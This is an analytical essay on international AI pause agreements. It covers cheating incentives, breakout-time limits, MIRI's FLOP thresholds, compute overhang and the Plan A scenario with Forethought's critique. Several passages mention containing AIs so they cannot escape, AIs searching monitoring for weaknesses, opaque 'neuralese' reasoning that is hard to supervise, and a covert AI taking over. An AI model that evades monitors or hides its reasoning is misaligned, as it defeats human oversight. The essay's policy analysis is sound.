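Parshall's rule for choosing a target has the same form as Gan's. A rational actor cheats only if its chance of getting caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). With Gan's gain of 0.7 and penalty of 1.5, the threshold is the same 32%. But a government that expects to gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from discovery will cheat unless its chance of getting caught is at least 90%.

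However, two years is a long time to wait when the follower can catch up in a year or less. An inspection rate that gives a 95% chance of detection within two years gives only about 53% within six months. The estimate also assumes that the electricity records are accurate, that the site uses grid power and that inspectors recognise the chips on every visit. These assumptions suit a company hiding from its own government, but a state hiding its own project could falsify the records, generate its own power or keep inspectors out.

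### How far to trust the model

The logic of Gan's model is sound, but the specific dates deserve much less confidence.

The AI Futures Project spent less than a week on the proposals that supplied several of the inputs, and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress. Nobody can check the twelve-month catch-up time against experience, because the leading American companies have never all stopped at once. Gan says he knows of no evidence for the values he assigns to survival and control.

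The result depends heavily on those values. The example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario behind the rest of the model has 80%. With the scenario's risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first keep waiting, because joining the race would be too dangerous. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. The threat would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race safe enough, and the agreement would then hold only until month 10.4. If the risk were much lower, with a 25% chance of catastrophe from full-speed development by one country, pausing would be worth so little that the agreement would fail almost immediately.

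Computing power may also grow more slowly than Gan assumes. If it doubles about every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, his equations give month 27 or so as the last month of cooperation, instead of month 18.9.

The research elasticity is even less certain. It is probably below one, because parallel projects duplicate some of each other's work, and Tadepalli makes the same assumption about research effort in general. But researchers disagree about how much extra chips help. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether computing power and research labour can replace each other. It found that they can do so easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

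If the second version is right, extra chips would speed up a follower that has plenty of researchers and too few chips, but would do little for one short of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to expect a shortage of chips, since laboratories often use a large part of their computing power for experiments. Past data cannot easily settle the matter because, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), computing power and software improved together, so researchers may credit one with gains that came from the other.

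In Gan's equations, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 has the same effect on the follower as making computing power double every three months, so cooperation would end around month 11. With an elasticity of 0.25, cooperation would probably last until too little of the pause remained for cheating to succeed.

The 6.89-month window also matters only if passing the frozen leader is decisive. In Gan's calibration, the leader reaches the most advanced system first, because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed once the follower has nothing left to learn from the leader. The follower would have to use its temporary lead before the leader recovered, perhaps by disabling the leader's data centres or stealing its models.

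Gan also assumes that the follower cheats with its entire national AI programme, which makes the response window look too short for the kind of secret project that worries most supporters of a pause. Under an agreement with inspections, the follower would more likely have to use a small hidden share of its chips. With a hundredth of the chips and an elasticity of 0.5, its own research would run at a tenth of the speed, and the approximate formula gives a catch-up time of about 25 months instead of 12. Even that is probably too short, because the formula doesn't slow the project's learning from the leader, although testing the leader's ideas and training models with them also takes chips. But a small project is harder to find, so detecting it would take longer.

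If computing power and research capacity stopped growing when the pause began, the follower in Gan's example would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it cheated on the first day or three years later. Limiting chips might not be enough to keep that time constant. Better methods, more researchers or more efficient AI assistants could each speed up the follower's research on the chips it already had, and other countries would again have less time to respond the longer the pause lasted.

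## Setting the limits of a pause by breakout time

Under the September 2026 proposal to copy the Iran deal, governments designing a pause would first decide how much time they need to respond if someone broke it. They would then set the limit on AI far enough from danger to give them that time. Governments could instead choose the limit first and then work out how long it would leave them to respond.

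### A limit measured in time

The proposal's author prefers this to three simpler limits: freezing companies at their present level, banning only systems that are themselves dangerous, and capping chips or the size of training runs. Under the proposal, a system would be legal only if a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would still need a set length of time to reach a dangerous one. The argument has four premises:

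- A permitted system can be harmless and still leave a violator too close to a dangerous one. Better AI speeds up AI research, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60% to 80%.
- Experts can estimate how long the remaining distance would take.
- Governments can lengthen that time by reducing the number of chips or by removing the most capable models.
- Monitors will catch a violator before the time runs out.

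The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years, measured up to either AI that does AI research without people or AI that can help carry out a biological attack. The author thinks one year would be enough for slow institutions to react, partly because many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. The extra time is a margin for error. If governments aimed for three years and really had one, they could still respond, but if they aimed for one year and really had four months, they might not.

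In September the author guessed that fully automated AI research was one to two years away at the current pace. A pause at the existing frontier would then fall short of the target or barely meet it, so governments would have to move back from the frontier. The author's instinct was that governments should destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author wrote the proposal quickly to publish it before a US-Chinese summit, and admits that parts of it are underspecified.

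### MIRI's limits on training size

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits the FLOP used in training but sets no target for breakout time. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published six months later, keeps the same FLOP limits.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and can monitor it |
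| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model from before the agreement | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, including those that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and could fine-tune them within the limit in the last row. An actor that spent $1 million on fine-tuning, as in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, would use about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and so break that limit.

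MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limits use FLOP. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but testers can measure a model's capabilities only after training, which may be too late. Developers can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, so they are unlikely to cross the limit by accident, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring chips. However, FLOP is only loosely connected to capability, because data and methods matter too, and researchers understand less well how much a model gains from later training or from using more computing power to answer.

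MIRI chose low numbers because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train superintelligence, or an AI that can replace AI researchers. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake at once. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million and is a quarter the size of the run behind DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025. A commenter on MIRI's explanation points out that the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risk, and a California law uses 10²⁶ to define frontier models. MIRI's limit is lower than both, and it is much stricter because those laws put duties on developers but do not ban the training.

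Scher and colleagues at MIRI calculate that a violator with 16 unmonitored H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how much longer the violator would then need to reach a dangerous system.

### Harmless but too close

Even a limit that allows only harmless systems might leave little breakout time. In Gan's model, if a pause allowed systems up to the halfway point of his capability scale, a leader that broke the pause would need only three months to reach AI that outperforms all human scientists.

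The premise would hold even if progress never accelerated. A limit just below a dangerous capability leaves little breakout time at any steady speed, and acceleration shortens it further.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes a related objection to plans that stop a company only when auditors doubt that its next model is safe. A company that waits until the last moment to stop may find stopping harder than it expected. He adds that criminals or hostile states could steal a company's methods and use them, even if the company never built a dangerous model. Research that is legal under a pause can therefore shorten a violator's breakout time.

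This is the best-supported of the four premises, and it also exposes a weakness in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that just running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. On that view, leaving those models in use was safe. This is harder to defend now that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, even without a measured speed-up. MIRI's limits would keep newly trained models weak, but a violator could still start from the strongest existing ones and use them as research assistants.

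### Estimating the distance

The weakest premise is that experts can estimate the time to danger. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. From the end of 2026, those dates are between one and seven years away, a wider range than the author's threefold margin would cover. Companies tend to expect automated AI research early. MIRI notes that OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help.

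These forecasts are also for leading companies in an open race, with more chips every year, rather than for an actor breaking a pause. A government that abandoned a pause and took over its companies' data centres might move at a similar speed. Gan assumes that a hidden project with a hundredth of the chips would do its own research at about a tenth of the speed, so one to two years would become ten to twenty. The same frontier could therefore meet the target breakout time for a hidden project but not for an open breach. The author imagines a violator with ample resources, which suggests an open breach, but a treaty would need to specify how many chips count as ample.

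AI companies predict how good a large model will be by training several small ones, finding how the error falls as FLOP rise, and extending the line. MIRI sees two obstacles to using this method to set a limit. A model's error on a test text is a poor guide to whether it can do research or help an attacker, and the extended line is reliable only if methods and data stay the same. If a pause froze methods and data, the second obstacle would largely disappear, and MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible. Governments would still have to choose the first limits before they had their best estimates.

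For biological attacks, it may already be too late to lengthen breakout time to the proposal's target of two years. If a released model needs only fine-tuning to give an attacker serious help, breakout time is days or months, and destroying closed models or limiting large training runs could not bring it back up to two years. The target is realistic only for automated research, or for biological capabilities still well beyond the best open-weight models.

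A safety margin and a low limit both address this uncertainty, but they rest on different evidence. The author's margin multiplies a forecast, so it fails if the forecast is wrong by more than a factor of three. MIRI's limit is based mainly on experience, since people have already trained many models with about 10²⁴ FLOP and none has caused a catastrophe. Experience is a firmer basis than a forecast as long as the methods stay the same, but Scher and colleagues accept that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective.

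Being cautious about AI also means giving up more than a driver does by stopping in fog. MIRI acknowledges that a limit set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value. Amodei opposes a pause partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. And no training limit would help if a tiny amount of compute turned out to be dangerous. Another commenter on MIRI's explanation thinks superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter wants a plan that does not depend on one.

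### What destroying weights would gain

Destroying every closed model would delay a violator by at most roughly the time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones, assuming the violator worked at the pace that was normal before the pause, because the violator could still start from the best open-weight model. The author estimated that lag at six to eight months in September, but by early December it was about three months on general tests.

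This gain can disappear quickly. Fable 5.1 is on the author's list of models to destroy, but anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a similar general score.

A laboratory that deleted a model would still have the people, data and methods that produced it. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, it could repeat a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest on record, in less than five months. With a million H100s, it would need about two weeks. It would also have to repeat the later stages of training, but it would already know what worked.

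Some evidence suggests that a laboratory's research would slow only a little if it could not use its newest model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Deletion is a stronger measure than a waiting period because the company loses the new model for good, but deleting only the newest model gains little if the next-best one is almost as good.

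Deletion is also hard to verify, and a government that planned to cheat would keep a copy. Its breakout time would stay the same, while honest governments would lose their best models and find it harder to catch up with the cheater.

Destroying a model's weights does have two lasting benefits if the deletion is genuine. Nobody can steal the model afterwards, which matters more in a long pause, and developers who are behind can no longer train on its answers. The AI Futures Project similarly argues for slowing American companies even without a treaty, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to imitate or steal. Both benefits are greatest if governments act before a model has leaked and while open-weight models are still far behind.

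### How far chips would have to fall

Governments can keep reducing chips after they run out of models to delete, so chips are the main way to lengthen breakout time. If research speed rises with the number of chips to the power ε, the research elasticity, then:

cut in chips = (increase in breakout time)^(1/ε)

Doubling the breakout time takes a fourfold cut in chips if we use Gan's value of 0.5 for the elasticity of research speed with respect to chips. A twofold cut would be enough if research speed were proportional to chips, but an elasticity of 0.25 would require a sixteenfold cut.

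The table applies the formula to the author's guess of one to two years, with an elasticity of 0.5. Each cut is relative to the number of chips assumed in that guess. The last two columns show the results if governments also destroy closed weights and gain either three months (the December lag) or seven months (the middle of the author's range).

| Time to danger now | Target | Cut in chips, keeping all weights | Cut if deletion gains 3 months | Cut if deletion gains 7 months |
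|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 3 years | 9 times | 5.8 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 years | 3 years | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

When breakout time is only a year, adding a few months through deletion would let governments keep many more chips, so deletion would be worth considering if inspectors could verify it. Even with deletion, governments would need a large cut in chips to extend breakout time to three years.

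The author gives a simpler example of the trade-off between models and chips. A pause that allowed GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one that allowed the older Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the chips makes research take only 41% longer. If a violator starting from GPT-6 needed 18 months with the larger number of chips, it would need about 25 with the smaller number. The two pauses would therefore have the same breakout time only if starting from Fable 5.0 added seven or eight months of work. The author calls the equivalence approximate, but negotiators who took it to mean that halving the chips doubles the breakout time would badly overestimate the effect of cutting chips.

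Larsen and Dean's (2026) proposal for companies, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, gives a rough check on the formula. They suggest that auditors verify how AI companies use their computing power, and that no company use more than 15% of it to make AI more capable. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. In their sample disclosure, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research. Cutting that to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction, so by the square-root rule a year's work would take about two years. This fits their estimate if runaway progress is about a year away. But the sample figures are only an illustration, and Gan took many of his inputs from the same group, so the agreement only weakly supports the formula.

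The cut has to apply to every chip that a violator could use. Larsen and Dean would let companies move computing power from research to serving customers, but a government that broke a pause could move it back. The government could also combine several companies' data centres, which a cap on each company's chips would not prevent. To make an open breach take twice as long, a country would have to give up three quarters of the chips it could combine, including many that run useful services.

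Scher and colleagues considered going further by having governments dismantle the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI, because they expect that monitors can track chips and check their use. Their choice therefore depends on monitoring, as the author's does.

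### Catching a violator in time

A safety margin in the breakout time gives no protection if inspectors plan their work around the longer figure. Suppose they visit enough sites to have a 95% chance of finding a secret project within three years, and are equally likely to find it in any month it remains hidden. If the breakout takes one year, their chance of finding it in time is 63%. If governments also need three months to decide and act, that chance falls to 53%. Monitoring has to work within the shortest plausible breakout time, which the author puts at one year. The time it takes to find the site matters more than how often top officials meet.

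Other countries don't need to detect an open breach, but they have to be able to stop it. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and would allow narrow attacks on facilities as a last resort. A country that wanted to leave legally would have to give 12 months' notice, according to MIRI. During that year, other members could act to ensure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. This is much stronger than a notice period alone, but a country determined to build superintelligence might refuse to cooperate.

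### Tightening the limits

The author expects that some people would continue illegal research and publish the results. In an invented example, a pause allows Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes AI 20% more efficient. The authority in charge would then consider destroying Model 8 and lowering the limit to Model 7. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, the authority could not take the model back, so it would reduce the number of chips any organisation could hold.

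The author admits that capability and efficiency can't be measured on a single scale. If the leaked method simply made each chip do 20% more useful research, a 17% cut in chips would offset the gain and everyone could keep Model 8. But repeated cuts compound. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, countries would have to give up a third of their remaining chips every year to offset the gains, and after five years they would have about an eighth of their original chips.

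These adjustments would restore the breakout time for a violator using declared chips, because inspectors can see those chips leave service. A hidden project would keep its own chips and any models it had copied, and would gain the leaked method. Other countries would have to find it sooner, because tightening the rules for everyone else would not slow it down.

### Who would make the estimate

In MIRI's draft, a technical body would test newly trained models and propose changes to the training limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and either could veto a change, so the old limit would return if they disagreed about a new danger.

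An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 countries. If they could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority could approve the change. Majority approval would make it easier to keep a tighter limit, but the United States or China could be outvoted on the future of its own AI industry. The veto makes the agreement easier for both to join, but one of them might block a necessary change.

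A limit based on breakout time would give the United States and China more to disagree about. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so if all closed models were deleted, the United States would lose most of its lead and China would lose much less. Chinese officials might therefore favour a short estimate of breakout time that required deletion, and American officials a longer one that did not. Each side would also know things about its own unreleased models that the other could not check.

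Similar disputes are likely even within one country. Lifland wants governments to have the power to block models, but he thinks that, given the present state of the science, they cannot avoid contested judgements about which ones to block. Westover expects that pressure to keep going will often win when the evidence is unclear. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were all obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, even though the heads of several leading companies had called for one. An agreement to destroy those companies' best products would be far harder to reach than an agreement to slow down.

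The Iran deal suggests a way around some of these problems. American negotiators turned their goal of a one-year breakout time into limits on centrifuges and uranium, which Iran could accept without agreeing with the American estimate behind them.

Governments could use AI breakout time in the same way. Each would estimate it privately, then negotiate limits on training and numbers of chips, which inspectors can check. The two sides would not have to agree on an estimate, as long as each thought the limits gave it enough time. They would still need to renegotiate when methods improved, and neither could be sure its own estimate was right.

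## Whether computing power should keep growing during a pause

Governments that agree to limit chips can cut their number, freeze it or let it grow under inspection. The most detailed pause plan of 2026 lets it grow, even though more chips shorten breakout time. If companies keep building chips while they hold back from training stronger models, progress could be very fast once the pause ends, a risk known as overhang.

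### The older argument

Many people encountered the overhang argument in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Critics replied that chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so the first models trained after it would be far ahead of the last ones trained before it, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between.

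AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. If progress resumes at its old rate, a one-year pause delays everything by a year. If developers instead catch up with where they would have been, the pause causes no lasting delay and is followed by a period of faster progress. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

Gan's model gives an intermediate result. In the model, the leader has more chips after a pause and so moves from automated engineering to AI that outperforms all human scientists in less time than before.

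| Length of the pause | Time needed after restarting | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | none |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 60 months | about 1 month | about 43 months |

The last row extends his formula to a five-year pause. This would still delay the most advanced system by three and a half years, but the most dangerous stretch of progress would then take about a month.

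The main reply to the older argument is that governments don't have to release all the chips at once. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that after a one-year pause a laboratory could keep to the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power, rather than the half it would have needed before, and could put the rest into safety research.

The pause also gives researchers time to make AI safer. In Gan's model of agreements, a two-year joint pause with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though chips keep accumulating. This result assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance falls only from 99% to 79%.

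History is little help in deciding whether computing power should keep growing during a pause. The great powers limited their navies by treaty between 1922 and 1936, and the United States later built aircraft carriers very quickly. But it was at war by then, and would probably have built them even without the earlier treaties.

A gradual release is possible only while the agreement holds. If the agreement collapses, each country has a reason to use all its chips to move faster.

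### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it expects them to do. Larsen, a co-author, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move almost all existing ones to data centres that both countries can audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, put the cost of the first monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion. Monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

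Both countries then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the ceiling when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. For several years, huge numbers of these AIs work on making more powerful systems safe, inside data centres designed to keep them from escaping. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 if that work succeeds; otherwise, the pause can continue.

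From about 2030, most of the permitted progress comes from adding chips. Companies can still look for better algorithms, but they have to publish what they find, and an international body called the Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use.

The authors prefer growth in chips to progress in algorithms partly because a covert project can copy a published method but not a data centre. Extra chips also let developers choose safer methods that waste computing power. For example, many current models reason in written steps that people can read. Reasoning only in a model's internal numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", might be more efficient but much harder to supervise. With enough chips, both countries could ban neuralese and still reach the same capability.

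Publishing methods should also discourage companies from investing in new ones, because rivals could copy them at once. The AI Futures Project regards this as an advantage. A commenter on its launch announcement reports that one of the authors has since accepted that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

*Introducing Plan A* argues against simply stopping for fifty years, because any agreement to do so probably wouldn't last that long. It cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades. Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Covert projects and better methods would also weaken a long pause.

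### The "dry tinder" critique

The most developed objection to Plan A is Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. It compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then builds enormous structures out of dry wood to study and guide the flames. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

The fire is an intelligence explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement that runs out of control. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, ten times as much computing power would make one about five times faster. Under Plan A, computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The speed-up is therefore:

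speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

Two tenfold increases in computing power speed up research by a factor of 25, and four speed it up by a factor of 625, which Forethought rounds to 600. The table compares this with Gan's square-root rule, under which research speed depends less on computing power, and with a lower elasticity of 0.25.

| Assumption | Speed-up by 2033 | What takes a year in 2030 would take | Speed-up by 2040 | What takes a year in 2030 would take |
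|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times faster per tenfold increase | 25 times | 2 weeks | about 600 times | 15 hours |
| Square root (Gan) | 10 times | 5 weeks | 100 times | under 4 days |
| Elasticity of 0.25 | 3.2 times | 4 months | 10 times | 5 weeks |

The figures for 2040 also depend on how many chips countries build. The AI Futures Project expects computing power to grow about fivefold a year until 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034. Over the decade, computing power would grow 2,500-fold to 40,000-fold, giving speed-ups of about 240 to 1,600 times by the first rule. A single country would have only some of these chips, but with China's planned fifth of the total in 2040, an intelligence explosion would still take only about two days.

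In 2033, the choice between the first two rules matters because governments in constant contact might be able to respond within five weeks but not within two. By 2040, both rules leave only hours or days to respond.

These times are probably too short. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research takes time however many chips are available. An experiment might need a week to give a result, for example. If such waiting made up a tenth of the year, no number of chips could bring the total below about five weeks, and going from a 25-fold to a 600-fold speed-up would save only about two weeks. The estimate of a fivefold speed-up per tenfold increase in computing power is also a judgement about systems that don't exist. Forethought applies it four times over, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

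The overhang would include methods as well as chips. Companies would publish even the methods that the Consortium bans, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them immediately. More countries and companies would also become able to start an intelligence explosion during the 2030s, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another was about to. Forethought therefore thinks the overhang would make the pause less stable and its collapse more dangerous.

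How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

The AI Futures Project agrees that this is a problem. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the deal broke down, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times more computing power than it would otherwise have had. Another of the plan's authors thinks the result could easily be more dangerous than no slowdown, unless governments prepare for it. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the preparations would work.

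### Data centres that the other side can destroy

Under Plan A, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the data centres. Each would then fall back on "cold storage", a smaller stock of chips that the other can't threaten, divided roughly as computing power was before the deal. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

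The locations are meant to make the sites easy to destroy and pointless to seize. The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could destroy the chips before leaving. If the sites were deep inside each country's own territory, the two countries might fight over them, the owner might keep them, or the other country might decide that an attack was not worth it.

Forethought's first objection is that monitors might detect a breach too late. An intelligence explosion could finish during a delay of several days. Even if it did not, the violator could copy out its new weights and methods just before losing its data centres and start the next race with a lead. Monitoring would also have to withstand millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses in it. Forethought suggests that AIs everywhere should have safeguards against helping to find these weaknesses, though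 people trying to strengthen the monitoring would need similar help.

Destroying data centres might also fail. A country planning to break the deal could first secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, then disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to protect its data centres. Banning each country's military from the area around its own sites would make this harder. The arrangement gets complicated when a third power catches up. For example, if only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

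Forethought worries most that leaders would decline to give the order to destroy data centres. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would strike back. Plan A needs China to be willing to destroy American data centres, but the same reasoning would discourage it from doing so, because the United States would then destroy China's.

China would have other reasons to hesitate. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%, but China would have only 8% of the computing power in cold storage and the United States 80%. Destroying the data centres would cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the new robot-run industries, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Otherwise, a violator could quickly rebuild. Forethought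 points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its chip exports, and it expects far stronger pressure against an order like this.

This objection is the hardest to answer because better sensors and weapons don't solve it. To carry out the threat, leaders would have to keep believing that an intelligence explosion is worse than losing most of their industry, even as presidents and public mood change. Leaders might be more willing to withhold the encrypted messages, which is a milder step than bombing, but this fails if the violator has tampered with its chips.

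Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval as soon as they detect a breach. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy.

### How likely the deal is to break down

The AI Futures Project's forecasters think Plan A could easily fail. One estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously decline within its first ten years. Another estimates a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the other side to respond. He thinks an average breakdown would be slightly less bad than an average covert success, but that breakdown is the greater and more neglected risk because it is so much more likely.

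If the yearly risk were constant, a 50% chance of the deal failing within ten years would mean a risk of about 6.7% a year. The chance of failure would be 19% in the first three years, by which time computing power would have grown 100-fold, and 82% over 25 years. This helps to explain why the authors want results within a decade. It also makes what the world looks like if the deal breaks down about as important as the deal's terms.

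These numbers are judgements, and there are only a few arms control treaties to compare them to. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. They also report that Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, though he believes every alternative is worse.

One co-author gives the world a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing power that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The first two pauses are equally long, so the gap between them comes from what people do during the pause. He expects AI systems to do much of the safety research, and they need chips.

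### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

Forethought's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. If this agreement broke down, the race would resume with about as many chips as before. By the square-root rule, the difference in chip count alone would make the race ten times slower than one after three years of Plan A, and 100 times slower than one after ten years.

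Forethought also argues that a freeze keeps more options open. Governments that froze hardware first could add chips later if software progress proved too dangerous. Governments that built the chips first could change course only by destroying very expensive data centres and factories, whose owners would resist. Adding chips would take time, however. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory, and several years for some of the largest data centres. These delays would also give other countries warning if someone broke the freeze by building.

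Chips may also be easier to regulate than ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that regulation could do more than halve the speed of algorithmic progress, but trusts governments much more to control physical objects such as chips and factories. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its model subtly smarter. American officials, busy with other complaints, take months to react, and by then other companies have copied the method.

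Algorithmic progress might slow anyway if chips were scarce, because Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that many of the largest gains depend on large training runs. Another commenter, who spent months working on the scenario, thinks that heavy restrictions on chip supply alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

Better software for permitted models is also more useful to a covert project. To limit this, Forethought suggests tighter security, methods that work only at very large scale, and software fitted so closely to the permitted chips that it would run badly on others. Developers would also have to move sooner to less readable methods such as neuralese, when only weaker AIs would be available to help make those methods safe.

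Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software. Its argument about keeping options open is persuasive for chips but weaker for methods, because governments can dismantle a data centre but can't take back a leaked method. A freeze would therefore work best if software advanced slowly and the most useful discoveries stayed secret, but that secrecy would mean giving up much of the openness that Plan A relies on for safety research.

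### Removing the chips

Freezing computing power would leave existing chips in place, and better methods would gradually make them more dangerous. Researchers at MIRI have pointed out that if the world eliminated all advanced AI chips, any dangerous project would take a long time and be very easy to detect, because a violator would first have to rebuild the chip industry.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes that the United States, its allies and China do this on purpose, by destroying many of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print their circuits, and by breaking up the teams that know how to build more. The commenter expects that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would then take 10 to 20 years, even with an all-out effort. Governments could use that time to revive the agreement, whereas under Plan A they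 might have only days.

Scher and colleagues decided against this step, but their draft agreement would use export controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside it. They concede that the agreement's methods for detecting covert violations would not prevent open ones. That weakness would matter much less if a country that left the agreement had no chips to use.

Besides costing money, removing chips would deprive researchers of the AI systems that Plan A proposes to use for safety work. If racing resumed decades later, the world might have learned little in the meantime about how to control what it was building. The commenter is more hopeful, and thinks a century of ordinary political progress could leave the great powers on friendly terms before they resume AI development.

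One of Plan A's authors says that this option might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries about hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 of them would matter little strategically in a world with hundreds of millions. It would have only 0.05% of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario at the start of 2029. If governments had kept only, say, a million, it would have about a tenth as many as everyone else combined. He imagines that by 2040 such a project has methods 10 to 100 times as efficient as those of 2030 and is only a few years from automating AI research, while diplomats are still arguing about how to restart.

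The commenter thinks this is unlikely. Countries that had destroyed their own chip factories would clearly be serious about the pause, and their spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding a covert project. Other countries would then probably bomb it. Most AI chips may also fail after about five years of use, and the project could not buy replacements. Even if it built a very capable AI, the AI would have few other chips or robots to take over. Another participant replied that fear of AI does not remove the incentive to cheat, since each government could still gain an advantage from a system slightly stronger than the rules allow.

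A covert project's breakout time depends on its own chips and the methods its developers know, so removing everyone else's chips would not make it faster. There would also be fewer new methods to copy than under Plan A. But without chips, other countries would need years to restart development in response, so they would have to find the hidden site and shut it down before the project finished.
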